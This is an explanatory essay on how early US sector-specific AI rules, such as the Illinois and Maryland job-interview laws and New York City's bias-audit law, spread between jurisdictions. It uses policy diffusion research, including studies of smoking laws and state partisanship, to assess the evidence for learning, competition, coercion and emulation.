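# How early sector-specific AI rules spread to other sectors and jurisdictions

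## What sector-specific AI rules are, and what counts as one spreading

A sector-specific AI rule is a binding or supervisory rule on the use of artificial intelligence in one field, such as hiring, banking or medicine. Governments began with such rules. In the United States, where Congress has been slow to legislate, states, cities and federal agencies did much of the early work, and rules closely resembling some of theirs now exist elsewhere. Political scientists study this kind of spread as policy diffusion, which means that one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice, a definition that takes some work to apply even to two laws.

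The State of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2019), in force since 1 January 2020, applies to employers that use AI to analyse video interviews they ask job applicants to record. They must tell applicants in advance that AI will be used, explain how it works and what general characteristics it uses, and obtain their consent. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days. On 7 February 2020, seven Maryland delegates introduced HB 1202, the Maryland General Assembly's *Labor and Employment* (2020). It bars employers from using a facial recognition service to create a facial template, a machine-readable pattern of the applicant's face, during a job interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. Both chambers passed it, 133 to 0 and 45 to 0, and it took effect that October.

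If the Illinois law helped cause the Maryland one, Maryland would have been less likely to act had Illinois done nothing. There is some evidence for this. *Labor and Employment*, the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' (2020) note on the bill, summarised the Illinois law, so senators could at least read about the precedent before they voted. But the note began with a Washington Post report on interview software, *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (Harwell, 2019). The report described a product from the Utah firm HireVue that scored candidates on their facial movements, word choice and voice. More than 100 employers used it, and it had assessed more than a million job seekers. Two legislatures that looked at the same product could each have decided independently to require consent.

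These two explanations are hard to separate, because Harwell's article described both the problem and Illinois's "first-in-the-nation" law. A printout of the article, dated 3 March 2020, is in the Maryland legislature's online files, and a House committee heard HB 1202 that day. The department's note is good evidence of what legislators could know when they voted, but weak evidence of what the sponsors had in mind when they drafted the bill.

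The two key definitions in Maryland's hiring law, HB 1202, are of "facial recognition service" and "facial template". Both match word for word the definitions in the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), a bill about face recognition by government agencies that had its first reading on 24 January 2020. They cannot come from the Illinois act, which uses neither term. On 29 January a Maryland senator introduced the Maryland General Assembly's *Facial Recognition Privacy Protection Act* (2020), a general bill on the technology with the same two definitions, and HB 1202 followed on 7 February. Washington's legislators changed their definition of the service before they enacted it, as Justia's *2021 Revised Code of Washington* (2021) shows, so Maryland's law contains the earlier wording.

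Identical definitions are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they don't show who supplied the text. There is better evidence of this for the facial recognition bill in Washington State. Microsoft backed that bill, and a Microsoft lobbyist had passed a draft of it to lawmakers in Hawaii, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*. ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft* reports that Idaho legislator Britt Raybould said she had asked Microsoft for a draft and used it as the starting point for her own bill. A similar statement from the sponsors of HB 1202 would nearly settle where Maryland's text came from. Without one, the evidence is the similar wording and the closeness of the dates.

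### One field or many

An omnibus AI law covers AI in many fields at once. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. Colorado enacted another in 2024, which was billed as the country's first "comprehensive AI law" (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It covered AI systems with a material effect on people's access to education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, legal services and essential government services. Colorado repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, after complaints from the federal government and industry, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*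 (2026). It requires less than the original, mainly transparency, but it is still an omnibus law because it applies to a type of decision about consumers in any field where that decision is made.

Sector-specific rules stay inside one field. Some early American ones, by date:

- 2011: two federal bank regulators issue guidance on "model risk", the risk that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model.
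- 2011: Nevada becomes the first state to pass a law authorising driverless cars.
- 2021: Colorado restricts insurers' use of outside consumer data and algorithms that discriminate unfairly.
- 2021: New York City enacts Local Law 144, which, in the summary of the legal database AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, requires bias audits of AI hiring tools, that is, tests of whether a tool selects or scores groups of people at different rates.
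- 2025: the US Food and Drug Administration issues its current guidance on updates to medical AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), under which a manufacturer can have planned changes reviewed in advance.

Two entries are borderline cases under the definition. The bank guidance was a supervisory document, not a statute, and it covered quantitative models in general. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text from the OCC, which supervises national banks, excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks on its own). Banks that depart from it will not face supervisory criticism, so it is now hard to call it a rule on AI in any strong sense. The medical guidance does concern AI, but the statute behind it covers every type of device, as the FDA has explained to manufacturers.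 Many sector-specific AI rules are a field's ordinary rules extended to AI. This affects how far they can spread, because another field may lack the laws and institutions they depend on.

### What travels, and in which direction

The Maryland puzzle gets easier once the law comes apart into pieces. At least four things can move from one rule to another.

The idea behind a rule is a view that some use of AI needs regulating, and a rough sense of what the rule should achieve. The idea behind the interview laws is that applicants should agree before a machine assesses them. The instrument is the legal device that carries out the idea, such as a consent form, a bias audit, or a plan for future updates. A rule also has its exact wording and its enforcement practice, meaning who checks compliance, how often, and what happens to those who fail.

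Maryland's HB 1202 plausibly took its idea from Illinois, but its wording comes from Washington. Like the Illinois law, it requires the applicant's consent, but it omits that law's explanation requirement and right to deletion. The applicant's waiver need only state their name, the interview date, that they consent and whether they read the waiver. Neither Illinois nor Maryland wrote a penalty into its law, so Maryland had little to borrow on enforcement. Maryland's analyst expected the state's labour commissioner to handle any investigations within the existing budget.

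This mixture may have brought the Illinois idea to Maryland without much of its effect. Washington's drafters were thinking of cameras that identify people, and their definition covers technology "used for recognition or persistent tracking". Software that scores an applicant's expressions does not obviously do either, so a Maryland employer could argue that the product in Harwell's article falls outside the law. The argument is stronger still for software that analyses only words and voice. HireVue's chief psychologist told Harwell that facial movements could make up 29 percent of a score, with words and tone supplying the rest. The Illinois act avoids this problem because it covers any AI analysis of the video.

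In June 2017 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator, adopted the 2011 guidance on models with only technical changes, so the wording spread almost unchanged. In New York, the idea and the instrument spread from a city law to two state bills, but the bills' sponsors deliberately changed the wording and the enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Bills Push AI Worker Bias Guardrails Past NYC Law* (2024) reported that the bills kept the city's bias audit but made it broader and more detailed. The sponsors wanted to fix a specific fault in the city's law, which applies only where the automated tool plays a predominant role in the decision. JD Supra's *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that an employer can therefore avoid the law by keeping human managers in that role. The state bills would also let applicants sue employers and the tools' developers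 and vendors.

Observers most easily miss enforcement because it leaves the least text. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, confirmed in 2026 that he would not enforce the state's original 2024 AI act while its replacement was pending. A state that had copied the 2024 act in the meantime would have had a complete statute but no enforcement record.

A rule can spread to another jurisdiction, as the consent idea may have spread from Illinois to Maryland. It can spread to another sector, as when another state's hiring law used definitions that Washington wrote for government surveillance. It can also spread between levels of government, either up, as from New York City to the state legislature, or down, when a national government's position influences the states. Goodwin links Colorado's retreat to worries about overregulation that also showed in the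 Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in the May 2026 agreement among EU bodies to delay the AI Act. If that reading is right, the federal government and the EU both influenced Colorado, and what spread was reluctance to regulate.

### Diffusion and convergence

Convergence means that policies become alike, whether or not one government influenced another. Meseguer and Gilardi (2009), in *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?*, argue that it should be kept separate from diffusion, in which governments do influence one another, because neither implies the other. Countries that meet the same shock may independently choose the same policy, which is convergence without diffusion. Diffusion can also happen without convergence. If left-wing governments copy one another in adopting one policy while right-wing governments copy one another in adopting its opposite,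 policies across the whole group do not become more alike. A researcher who measured only how much policies vary would then wrongly conclude that each government was deciding alone.

Either possibility could explain similar AI rules. Legislatures responding separately to a product sold across the country can look as if they are copying one another. US privacy law raises the same doubt. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, counts at least nineteen states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws since 2018, most of which regulate automated decisions or profiling. Kohler notes that their requirements "echo" Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects. That resemblance could come from direct borrowing, from borrowing among the states, or from lawyers in several places reaching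 the same obvious answer. The New York bills, by contrast, were clearly influenced by the city's law but produced a different rule. Whether they count as "the same choice" depends on which of the four pieces is in question, since they match the city's law on the audit but not on the wording.

Researchers usually list four mechanisms of diffusion (learning, competition, coercion and emulation), but Meseguer and Gilardi want to drop coercion because they take diffusion to mean countries influencing one another without pressure. That is a fair definition, but the wider one is more useful for AI rules. Colorado rewrote its law partly in response to federal complaints, and the narrower definition would exclude this case, one of the clearest examples of one government influencing another.

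They also warn that scholars have mostly studied policies that spread explosively, which does little to explain why others spread slowly or not at all. Anyone who collects pairs like Illinois and Maryland risks the same mistake. Rules that nobody copied and bills that died in committee belong in the count, as do repeals, since legislatures can copy those too.

### Experiments, patchworks and early mistakes

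The Maryland bill was not based on evidence of how earlier rules had worked. The delegates introduced it 37 days after the Illinois act took effect, too soon for anyone to know whether consent helped applicants, and they took their definitions from a bill that was not yet law anywhere. People who favour early rules often call the states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that Kohler also uses in describing them as regulators of first resort. The argument is that one state tries a rule, others watch, and the good rules spread, which requires states to learn from one another's results.

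Opponents of early state rules have two worries, which people often confuse. The first is that the rules form a patchwork. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Employment* sorts American hiring rules into disclosure requirements, bias audits and bans on discrimination, and an employer who recruits nationally can face all three. New York City requires an annual independent audit. Illinois, since January 2026, requires notice when employers use AI in a range of employment decisions and forbids the use of zip codes as proxies for protected characteristics. California requires employers to keep AI-related records for four years. Each rule may be reasonable alone, but opponents object to their combined burden and to how little the rules have converged.

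The second worry is that too much convergence will spread an early mistake widely. Washington's face recognition law allows government agencies to use the technology in decisions about loans, housing or jobs as long as a trained person with authority to change the decision reviews it. Quartz reported that bills in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota had nearly identical language on this "meaningful human review". Jennifer Lee of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that people routinely defer to a computer's output, so the reviewer may change little. If Lee is right, uniform text would have replaced the patchwork of state rules with the same weak safeguard in every state.

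The number of states adopting a rule is poor evidence of how many legislatures independently weighed it and agreed, because cases that influence one another are not independent. Social scientists have recognised this since at least 1889 and call it Galton's problem. Five state bills share the same clause, but a Microsoft employee wrote Washington's law, by Quartz's account, and the company lobbied for the others, so the bills are closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

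## Learning, competition, coercion and emulation: how researchers tell them apart

The reason one government copies another's rule affects whether the copy is likely to be any good. A legislature that copies a hiring rule after seeing it reduce discrimination elsewhere has probably chosen well, while one that copies the same rule to resemble an admired neighbour may end up with a rule that does not suit it. The two cases look alike from outside, because in both the legislature adopts the rule some time after its neighbour does. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, noted that scholars often tested only for this neighbour effect and did not ask what produced it.

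The standard list of four mechanisms comes from a set of articles on why free markets and democracy spread so widely in the late twentieth century. Realists in international relations stressed pressure from powerful states, economists stressed rational learning, and sociologists stressed conformity. In the opening article, *Introduction*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) brought together coercion, competition, learning and emulation, and proposed testing them against the null hypothesis that each government decides independently, in response to domestic conditions. A 2007 book extended the tests, and Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons summed up the results in its last chapter, *Conclusion*.

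### What each mechanism predicts

Learning means adopting a rule because evidence from elsewhere suggests that it works. In the economists' version, officials update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose a councillor thinks there is a 50% chance that a smoking ban would hurt local restaurants. A nearby city then reports no losses, and the councillor judges such a report twice as likely if bans are harmless as if they are harmful. The councillor's probability that a ban is harmless rises from one half to two thirds, and a second, independent report of no losses raises it to four fifths. A report of losses would lower it. Researchers can therefore distinguish learning by checking whether success elsewhere makes adoption more likely and failure makes it less likely, regardless of who tried the rule first.

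Researchers who attribute a policy's spread to learning need to define what counts as success. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, distinguish three kinds of success, which are achieving the policy's goals, being easy to implement, and winning political support. A legislator who copies a popular rule that does nothing to reduce discrimination has still learned, but only about what wins political support.

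Competition means that a jurisdiction adopts, weakens or avoids a rule because of what its rivals do to attract business. If a jurisdiction is competing, its response should depend on who its rivals are. Many earlier studies measured competition by a country's general openness to trade, which does not capture its competitors' policies. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, gives an example from research on bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors. A country that sells mainly coffee to Europe is more likely to sign such a treaty if other sellers of coffee to Europe have signed, but not if the signatories sell steel to North America.

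Coercion means adopting or dropping a rule because a stronger government or body attaches a penalty, a condition or a legal bar. Simmons and colleagues ask for evidence of who the coercer was, that it wanted this policy, and how it applied the pressure. In an example from the 2007 book, countries joining the European Union opened their economies to foreign capital after the EU made this mandatory in the late 1980s. International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans had no such effect, and the IMF had never formally required the policy. Countries with IMF loans did sign more investment treaties, but the researchers suspected that governments willing to accept the IMF's terms also tended to want treaties.

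Emulation means copying a rule because of who adopted it, regardless of its results. Shipan and Volden, who call it imitation, compare it to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did, and compare learning to keeping away from a hot burner after seeing someone touch it. If a rule spreads by emulation, its adoption should therefore depend on who adopted it earlier and not on how it turned out for them. Sociologists add a broader version in which a policy comes to seem like something any modern government should have. According to Gilardi, the burden of proof then moves from the policy's supporters to its opponents.

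Emulation is the hardest of the four to measure. Simmons and colleagues suggest controlling for coercion, competition and learning, then looking for the influence of expert communities, or of a shared language or religion. That is sensible, but it makes emulation partly a leftover category. If a researcher measures learning badly, some of its effects will be attributed to emulation. Learning and emulation also overlap, because officials rarely have time to study every case. When Latin American governments considered pension privatisation, they looked at results, but mainly those of one famous country, Chile. They took the early rise in savings after Chile privatised its pensions in 1981 as proof of success, although other factors had caused most of the rise.

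### The weak evidence for rational learning

Garrett and colleagues concluded that competition and emulation did much to spread market reforms and democracy, and that coercion and learning were not particularly important. Competition was strongest where investors could see directly how a policy affected their returns, as with corporate taxes and treaty protection. Emulation explained a surprising amount of economic policy. For example, the more American-trained economists a country had, the more likely it was to privatise state companies. The researchers took care to rule out the possibility that governments already set on privatising had hired such economists.

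The evidence on learning was mixed. After the United States reformed its corporate tax in 1986, other rich countries followed, despite evidence that the new model did not work and would not work for them. A study of cuts in public employment found that governments responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy but ignored evidence that larger public sectors helped it. The Bayesian test should detect this asymmetry, because a government that is really learning would respond to both kinds of evidence. Investment treaties were more consistent with learning, since governments signed more of them in years when they were most clearly associated with foreign investment.

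Garrett and colleagues attribute the generally weak evidence for learning to how much information learning requires. For example, it proved very hard to show that privatisation made firms more profitable or economies more productive, even though economists long treated Britain's privatisations under Margaret Thatcher as an experiment from which the world had learned. Gilardi, reviewing a larger set of studies five years later, was more positive about learning and cited work in which growth records at home and abroad influenced the adoption of market reforms. They disagree partly because Garrett and colleagues asked whether governments learn in the way economics textbooks describe, while Gilardi also counted learning that is selective or influenced by ideology.

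Bias audits probably resemble privatisation more than investment treaties in this respect. Foreign investment figures are published, but there are no comparable figures for discrimination by hiring software, so legislators elsewhere have little evidence to learn from.

### Smoking laws in 675 American cities

Shipan and Volden tried to measure all four mechanisms in the same data. They followed the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a government that has not yet adopted a policy will do so in a given year. Once a city passed one type of restriction, it left the data for that type. The model controlled for city and state characteristics such as income, education, smoking rates,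 tobacco production and the strength of tobacco lobbyists.

Each mechanism had its own variable:

- For learning, they took the share of the state's population living in places that already had the restriction.
- For competition, they added up the population of cities within ten miles that lacked the restriction and divided it by the city's own population. A town beside a city five times its size scores 5.0 if neither has acted, and the city scores 0.2, because the town has more diners to lose.
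- For imitation, they recorded whether the nearest bigger city in the same state had already acted. For Oakland, that city is San Francisco.
- For coercion, they recorded whether the state had a similar law, and separately whether state law pre-empted local action, meaning that it barred cities from making their own rules.

The model's coefficients are on a logarithmic scale and need converting. Learning has a coefficient of 3.98 when it is the only mechanism in the model. Its variable is the share of the state's population covered by a given restriction, measured from 0 to 1, so an increase of ten percentage points is a change of 0.1. That change multiplies the odds of adoption, meaning the chance that a city acts divided by the chance that it does not, by e^(3.98 × 0.1) = 1.49, an increase of 49 percent. In the average year a city had a 1.5 percent chance of adopting a given restriction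 that it still lacked, and the higher odds raise that to about 2.2 percent. This is a large relative change in a rare event, and ten points is a big increase, because on average only 11 percent of a state's population was covered by such a law.

The table converts the other results in the same way. The last column uses each variable's value from two years earlier.

| Change | Odds of adoption, mechanism alone | All four together | All four, two years earlier |
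|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: ten points more of the state's population covered | 49% higher | 38% higher | 28% higher |
| Competition: one standard deviation more exposure to neighbours without the law | 33% lower | 26% lower | 21% lower |
| Imitation: nearest bigger city has acted | about three times as high | 58% higher | 28% higher |
| Coercion: state has a similar law | 26% lower | 29% lower | 34% lower |
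| Coercion: state law pre-empts local action | 94% lower | 94% lower | 94% lower |

The estimated effect of imitation shrinks most when all the mechanisms are included in one model. On its own, imitation triples the odds of adoption, but its coefficient falls by more than half once the learning variable is added. Likewise, about a fifth of the apparent learning effect came from imitating the nearest bigger city. A study that included only one of these variables would have attributed part of another's effect to it, and Shipan and Volden point out that most earlier studies had this design. The coercion estimates barely change, which suggests that pressure from the state is a separate process from influence between cities.

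Shipan and Volden expected the effect of imitation to fade faster than the effects of learning and competition. A city that copies its neighbour just to resemble it should do so quickly or lose interest, whereas evidence about a law, or the threat of losing customers, stays relevant for years. The last column tests this prediction. The imitation coefficient fell by nearly half, from 0.456 to 0.243, while the learning and competition coefficients fell by less than a quarter. This fits the prediction but is not strong evidence for it. The standard errors on the two imitation estimates are 0.155 and 0.175, so chance could account for much of the drop.

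A city whose state already restricts smoking has less reason to pass its own law, so the 26 percent drop after an ordinary state law may reflect redundancy more than coercion. Pre-emption is clearer evidence of coercion, because the state explicitly bars local laws and the effect is far too large to be redundancy. But a pre-emption law that takes effect after a delay can lead to more local rules. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which gave localities three months to pass smoking rules before its pre-emption law took effect. Localities passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

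Shipan and Volden's evidence for competition is limited to cities' fear of losing business. Cities held back from restricting smoking when their neighbours had no restriction, but the study found no sign that they held back to attract smokers from neighbours that did have one.

Most of these effects varied with city size. When the nearest bigger city acted, the odds of adoption rose by 59 percent for a city of 50,000 and by 34 percent for one of 500,000, and the effect vanished at about 1.2 million people. Larger cities responded more to the spread of laws across the state, and competition had no effect on a city of about 147,000 next to one of the same size. Big and small cities reacted similarly to coercion. The paper's explanation is that big cities have more professional governments, which can study what others have done. If the same holds for AI, a small state or city is more likely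 than California or New York to copy a prominent neighbour's rule without checking it.

### Opportunity is not learning

The learning variable measures how many people in the state live under a smoking law, which Shipan and Volden call the "opportunity to learn". It does not measure whether any of those laws worked. They argue that officials cannot learn from a policy nobody has tried and can learn more from one that affects many people. They add that cities rarely repealed smoking laws, so the laws were a political success, and that public health studies found such laws reduced smoking without hurting restaurants. More exposure therefore plausibly meant more favourable evidence.

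AI rules do not yet meet either condition. Colorado has already repealed its 2024 act, and the Illinois interview law had no track record when Maryland's delegates followed it. A researcher who put the share of Americans living under an AI hiring law into the same model could well get a positive coefficient. That result would be hard to call learning, because the share would rise just as fast if the laws were useless.

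Maggetti and Gilardi write that any valid measure of learning must include information on a policy's success or failure. They reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and found that researchers used different indicators for the same mechanism and the same indicator for different mechanisms. The number of earlier adopters is the worst case. Gilardi found that researchers had used it, or something close to it, as a sign of emulation, learning and competition. When a study reports that it "found learning", readers therefore have to check which indicator it used.

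Researchers have better measures where outcomes are easy to count. Gilardi describes a study of American health insurance for poor children that looked at pairs of states, in which one state might copy the other. States were more likely to copy programmes that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance. A similar study of AI hiring rules would need measurements of discrimination before and after each law.

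### Independent choices that look like diffusion

Even with good measures, researchers can mistake a common shock for diffusion. Maggetti and Gilardi compare this to people opening umbrellas because it is raining, not because they are copying each other. Shipan and Volden accounted for shocks that hit every city at once by letting the chance of adoption vary from year to year. That doesn't account for a shock that hits some places harder. For example, hiring software sold mainly to large employers would prompt laws first in the states where those employers recruit.

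States run by the same party often adopt the same policies, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are taking advice from one another. *How do public officials learn about policy* points out that these governments also face similar demands from their voters, so they may try the same solution at the same time without consulting anyone.

Lobbyists can also work in many places at once. Tobacco companies pursued state pre-emption laws to defeat strict local rules, so a run of such laws may reflect one industry's plan more than states watching one another. Cities tended to adopt more smoking laws where tobacco lobbyists were strong in the state capital, and Shipan and Volden cautiously suggest that health advocates gave up on the legislature and turned to city councils. The closest AI example so far is Microsoft's work on face recognition bills in several states.

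The most awkward objection is that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting alone. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, compared governments that learn only from their own experience with governments that also learn from one another. In their two-period model, governments choose among policies whose ideological positions they know in advance, but whose practical benefits they may discover only between the periods. Both versions of the model produced very similar patterns. Adam (2015), who studied the question with simulations, describes the rival explanation as individual problem-solving by independent states.

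Suppose a dozen similar states each require employers to disclose their use of AI, find after two years that disclosure changes little, and then require audits. If they started at different times, a map would show audits spreading outward from the early states, even though no legislator had looked at what other states did. Volden and colleagues compare a model in which states learn from each other with one in which they learn only from their own experience, and say that the differences could guide better tests. One test that follows from this logic is whether late starters skip disclosure. States that learn from others should go straight to audits, while states that learn only from themselves would try disclosure first.

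Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what officials see. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* reports on experiments in which American municipal officials read short descriptions of other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies and could choose to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. Stressing either that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere overcame this reluctance. The same officials therefore seem capable of both learning, which should depend on a policy's success, and emulation, which should depend on who adopted it. However, the experiments measured officials' interest in more information, not whether they went on to adopt a policy.

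### Public registers of AI systems

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) is an example of caution about mechanisms. It compares the public lists that governments and international bodies keep of AI systems in government use. These registers disclose information rather than set rules for one sector, but they raise the same question about copying. Das and Guha recorded which of 23 possible fields each register included, such as the system's name, its legal basis and how to appeal. They then scored each pair of registers by dividing the number of fields they shared by the number found in at least one of them.

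The average similarity score across 120 pairs of registers was 0.53. Das and Guha found no clear regional groups that would suggest neighbours copied each other. Chile and Colombia had the most similar registers, at 0.85, but Mexico's was nearly as close, at 0.83, to one that covers Europe. Registers launched within two years of each other scored 0.540 on average, and those launched further apart scored 0.504. When the researchers shuffled the launch dates among the registers many times, a gap at least as large appeared in about 18 percent of the shuffles (p = 0.184), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

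The researchers had decided beforehand that even a clear cluster would not identify a mechanism. Registers can look alike because governments share a template, but also because every register needs to name the system and the organisation responsible for it. Those were the two fields that all the registers had. The lack of clustering does not rule out diffusion, since governments may have borrowed the idea of a register and designed the fields themselves.

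To name a mechanism, Das and Guha would want evidence of relationships among the adopters, such as direct borrowing of a template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or policymakers' accounts of their design decisions. The Idaho legislator's account of asking Microsoft for a draft is evidence of this kind. To tell learning from emulation, a researcher would also need to know whether she had asked how the rule was working in Washington State.

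## Which governments adopt, and which kinds of policy travel

Researchers can work out which states tend to follow which, though often not why. For most of the late twentieth century, the best predictor of whether an American state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states already had it. Since about 2000, the best predictor has been whether states run by the same party had it. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, found this change in data on 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s.

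Most of the policies (549) come from a database that records when each state adopted laws on subjects as varied as kinship care and voter registration by mail. The other 53 come from economics working papers, so economists thought them important enough to evaluate. Party became more important in both groups. It also became more important within individual areas of law, so the change does not simply reflect a shift towards divisive subjects.

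### Scoring how similar the earlier adopters are

For each state that lacked a policy in a given year, DellaVigna and Kim checked whether more of its peer states had the policy than chance would explain. They defined peers in four ways: the geographically closest third of other states, the third most similar in population and economy, the third most similar in recent presidential votes, and the other states with the same party control. They classified party control by whether Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, Republicans held all three, or government was divided.

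The score is the probability that random adoption would have produced fewer adopters among the peers than there actually were, minus the probability that it would have produced more. It runs from −1, when the peers have clearly stayed away, to +1, when they have clearly adopted first.

Suppose 16 states have a policy and 5 of them are among a state's 15 nearest. Random adoption would put fewer than 5 there with probability 0.38 and more than 5 with probability 0.37. The score is the first probability minus the second, or 0.01, because the neighbours have adopted at about the national rate. If 10 of the 16 are nearby, the score is 0.998, and four more nearby adopters would barely change it. The score stays lower when very few states have adopted. If only one state has the policy and it is among the 15 nearest, the score is 0.68, because a lone random adopter would fall outside that group 32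 times in 47. Many early AI rules have about this few adopters.

### From neighbours to party

DellaVigna and Kim put the four scores into a yearly hazard model, similar to the one Shipan and Volden used for smoking laws, and estimated it decade by decade. The scores use the same scale, so their coefficients are comparable.

| Earlier adopters similar in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
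| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control of state government | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Distance predicts adoption in every decade, though the strength of the relationship varies somewhat. The two political measures were weak predictors until the 1990s and then became much stronger. In the 2010s the standard errors on distance and party control were 0.08 and 0.11, so it is less certain that party control was a stronger predictor than distance than that it became stronger over time.

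In the 2010s, a state had on average a 5 percent chance per year of adopting a policy it lacked. This calculation assumes that 5 percent is the chance when the state's party peers have adopted at the national rate (a score of 0), which gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. If the party peers have clearly moved first (a score of +1), the coefficient of 0.64 multiplies the odds by e^0.64 = 1.90, to 0.100, which is a yearly chance of about 9 percent. The chance of adopting the policy within ten years is then 61 percent instead of 40 percent. The 1990s coefficient of 0.17 would have raised the yearly chance only from 5 to 5.9 percent.

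This applies only where one party controls the whole state government. Adoption by other states with divided government did not predict whether a divided state would adopt.

DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of an imaginary policy that California adopts in 2000. With the 1990s coefficients, it spreads through the West and to demographically similar states such as Florida. With the 2010s coefficients, it goes mainly to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

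### Is party the cause?

DellaVigna and Kim stress that the hazard estimates are descriptive. Like-minded voters or a shared lobbyist could produce the same pattern even if no state followed another. The data show the year of each adoption, but not the text of the law or how the policy reached the state.

Data from 33 states with regular opinion surveys allow a partial test of whether voters are responsible. When the model included how closely voters agreed on policy questions, along with migration between states as a stand-in for the flow of information, the coefficient on the presidential vote for the 2000s and 2010s fell from 0.41 to 0.29. The coefficient on party control hardly moved, from 0.58 to 0.55. Voters' opinions therefore explain some of the resemblance between states that vote alike, but almost none of it between states governed by the same party.

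States divided along party lines over expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. From 2014 the federal government offered to pay the full cost of newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 percent after that. Republican-voting states delayed or refused, even though more of their residents stood to benefit. When states first set up Medicaid in the 1960s, their presidential votes did not predict how early they joined.

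To estimate the causal effect of party control, DellaVigna and Kim used an event study, which followed states before and after 118 switches from divided government to control by one party between 1990 and 2020. They classed each policy as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral by the presidential votes of the states that had already adopted it. After a switch, the yearly chance of adopting a policy that matched the new government's leaning rose by about 2 percentage points relative to policies of the opposite leaning, a large effect given an average chance of about 5 percent. Adoption of neutral policies did not rise, so unified control did not simply make legislating easier. The 141 switches between 1950 and 1989 had no partisan effect.

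Voters who give one party full control may also want its policies, so the event study may not isolate the effect of party control. It is still much better evidence than the hazard model that party control itself now matters.

DellaVigna and Kim sorted the policies from the economics papers into effective and ineffective ones, and found that the role of party had grown for both. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes good rules spread because they work. However, DellaVigna and Kim could not measure effectiveness for most of the 602 policies.

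### What makes a policy easy to copy

Some policies spread more easily than others, whoever is in government. The reference article *Policy Diffusion* lists five attributes that the sociologist Everett Rogers proposed to explain how quickly an innovation spreads. In his theory, an innovation spreads faster when it is better than what it replaces (relative advantage), fits existing practice (compatibility), is easy to try on a small scale (trialability), and has results that others can easily see (observability). It spreads more slowly when it is hard to understand and use (complexity).

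Makse and Volden (2011), in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, applied this scheme to 27 criminal justice policies in the US states between 1973 and 2002. They found that attributes including relative advantage, complexity and compatibility affected how likely states were to adopt a policy, how far adoption followed geography, and how much learning mattered. A single coefficient for "neighbours" or "learning" therefore averages over policies that spread in different ways.

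The policies in DellaVigna and Kim's data also spread in different ways. The Medicaid expansion spread along political lines, while a uniform law on transferring property to minors spread in no obvious pattern. Bans on employers asking about applicants' past pay, which regulate hiring as many early AI rules do, spread along both geographic and political lines.

By Rogers's attributes, a duty to tell job applicants about AI should spread more easily than a bias audit. Employers already give applicants notices and consent forms, and a legislature can easily try another one. An audit requires auditors, data on applicants' race and sex, and an agreed measure of bias. An audit could have the greater relative advantage if it reduces discrimination, but the results of either rule are hard to observe from outside the firm. This ranking is a prediction based on evidence from one field, criminal justice,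 where the state runs the prisons and courts itself, whereas a hiring rule has to work through private employers.

### AI laws up to 2022

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, found 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. In their hazard model of when each state first passed an AI law, states under unified Democratic control were more likely to pass one, but the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Adoption by bordering or ideologically similar states had no significant effect. Higher unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer adoptions, which Parinandi and colleagues attribute to legislators' fear of seeming indifferent to jobs.

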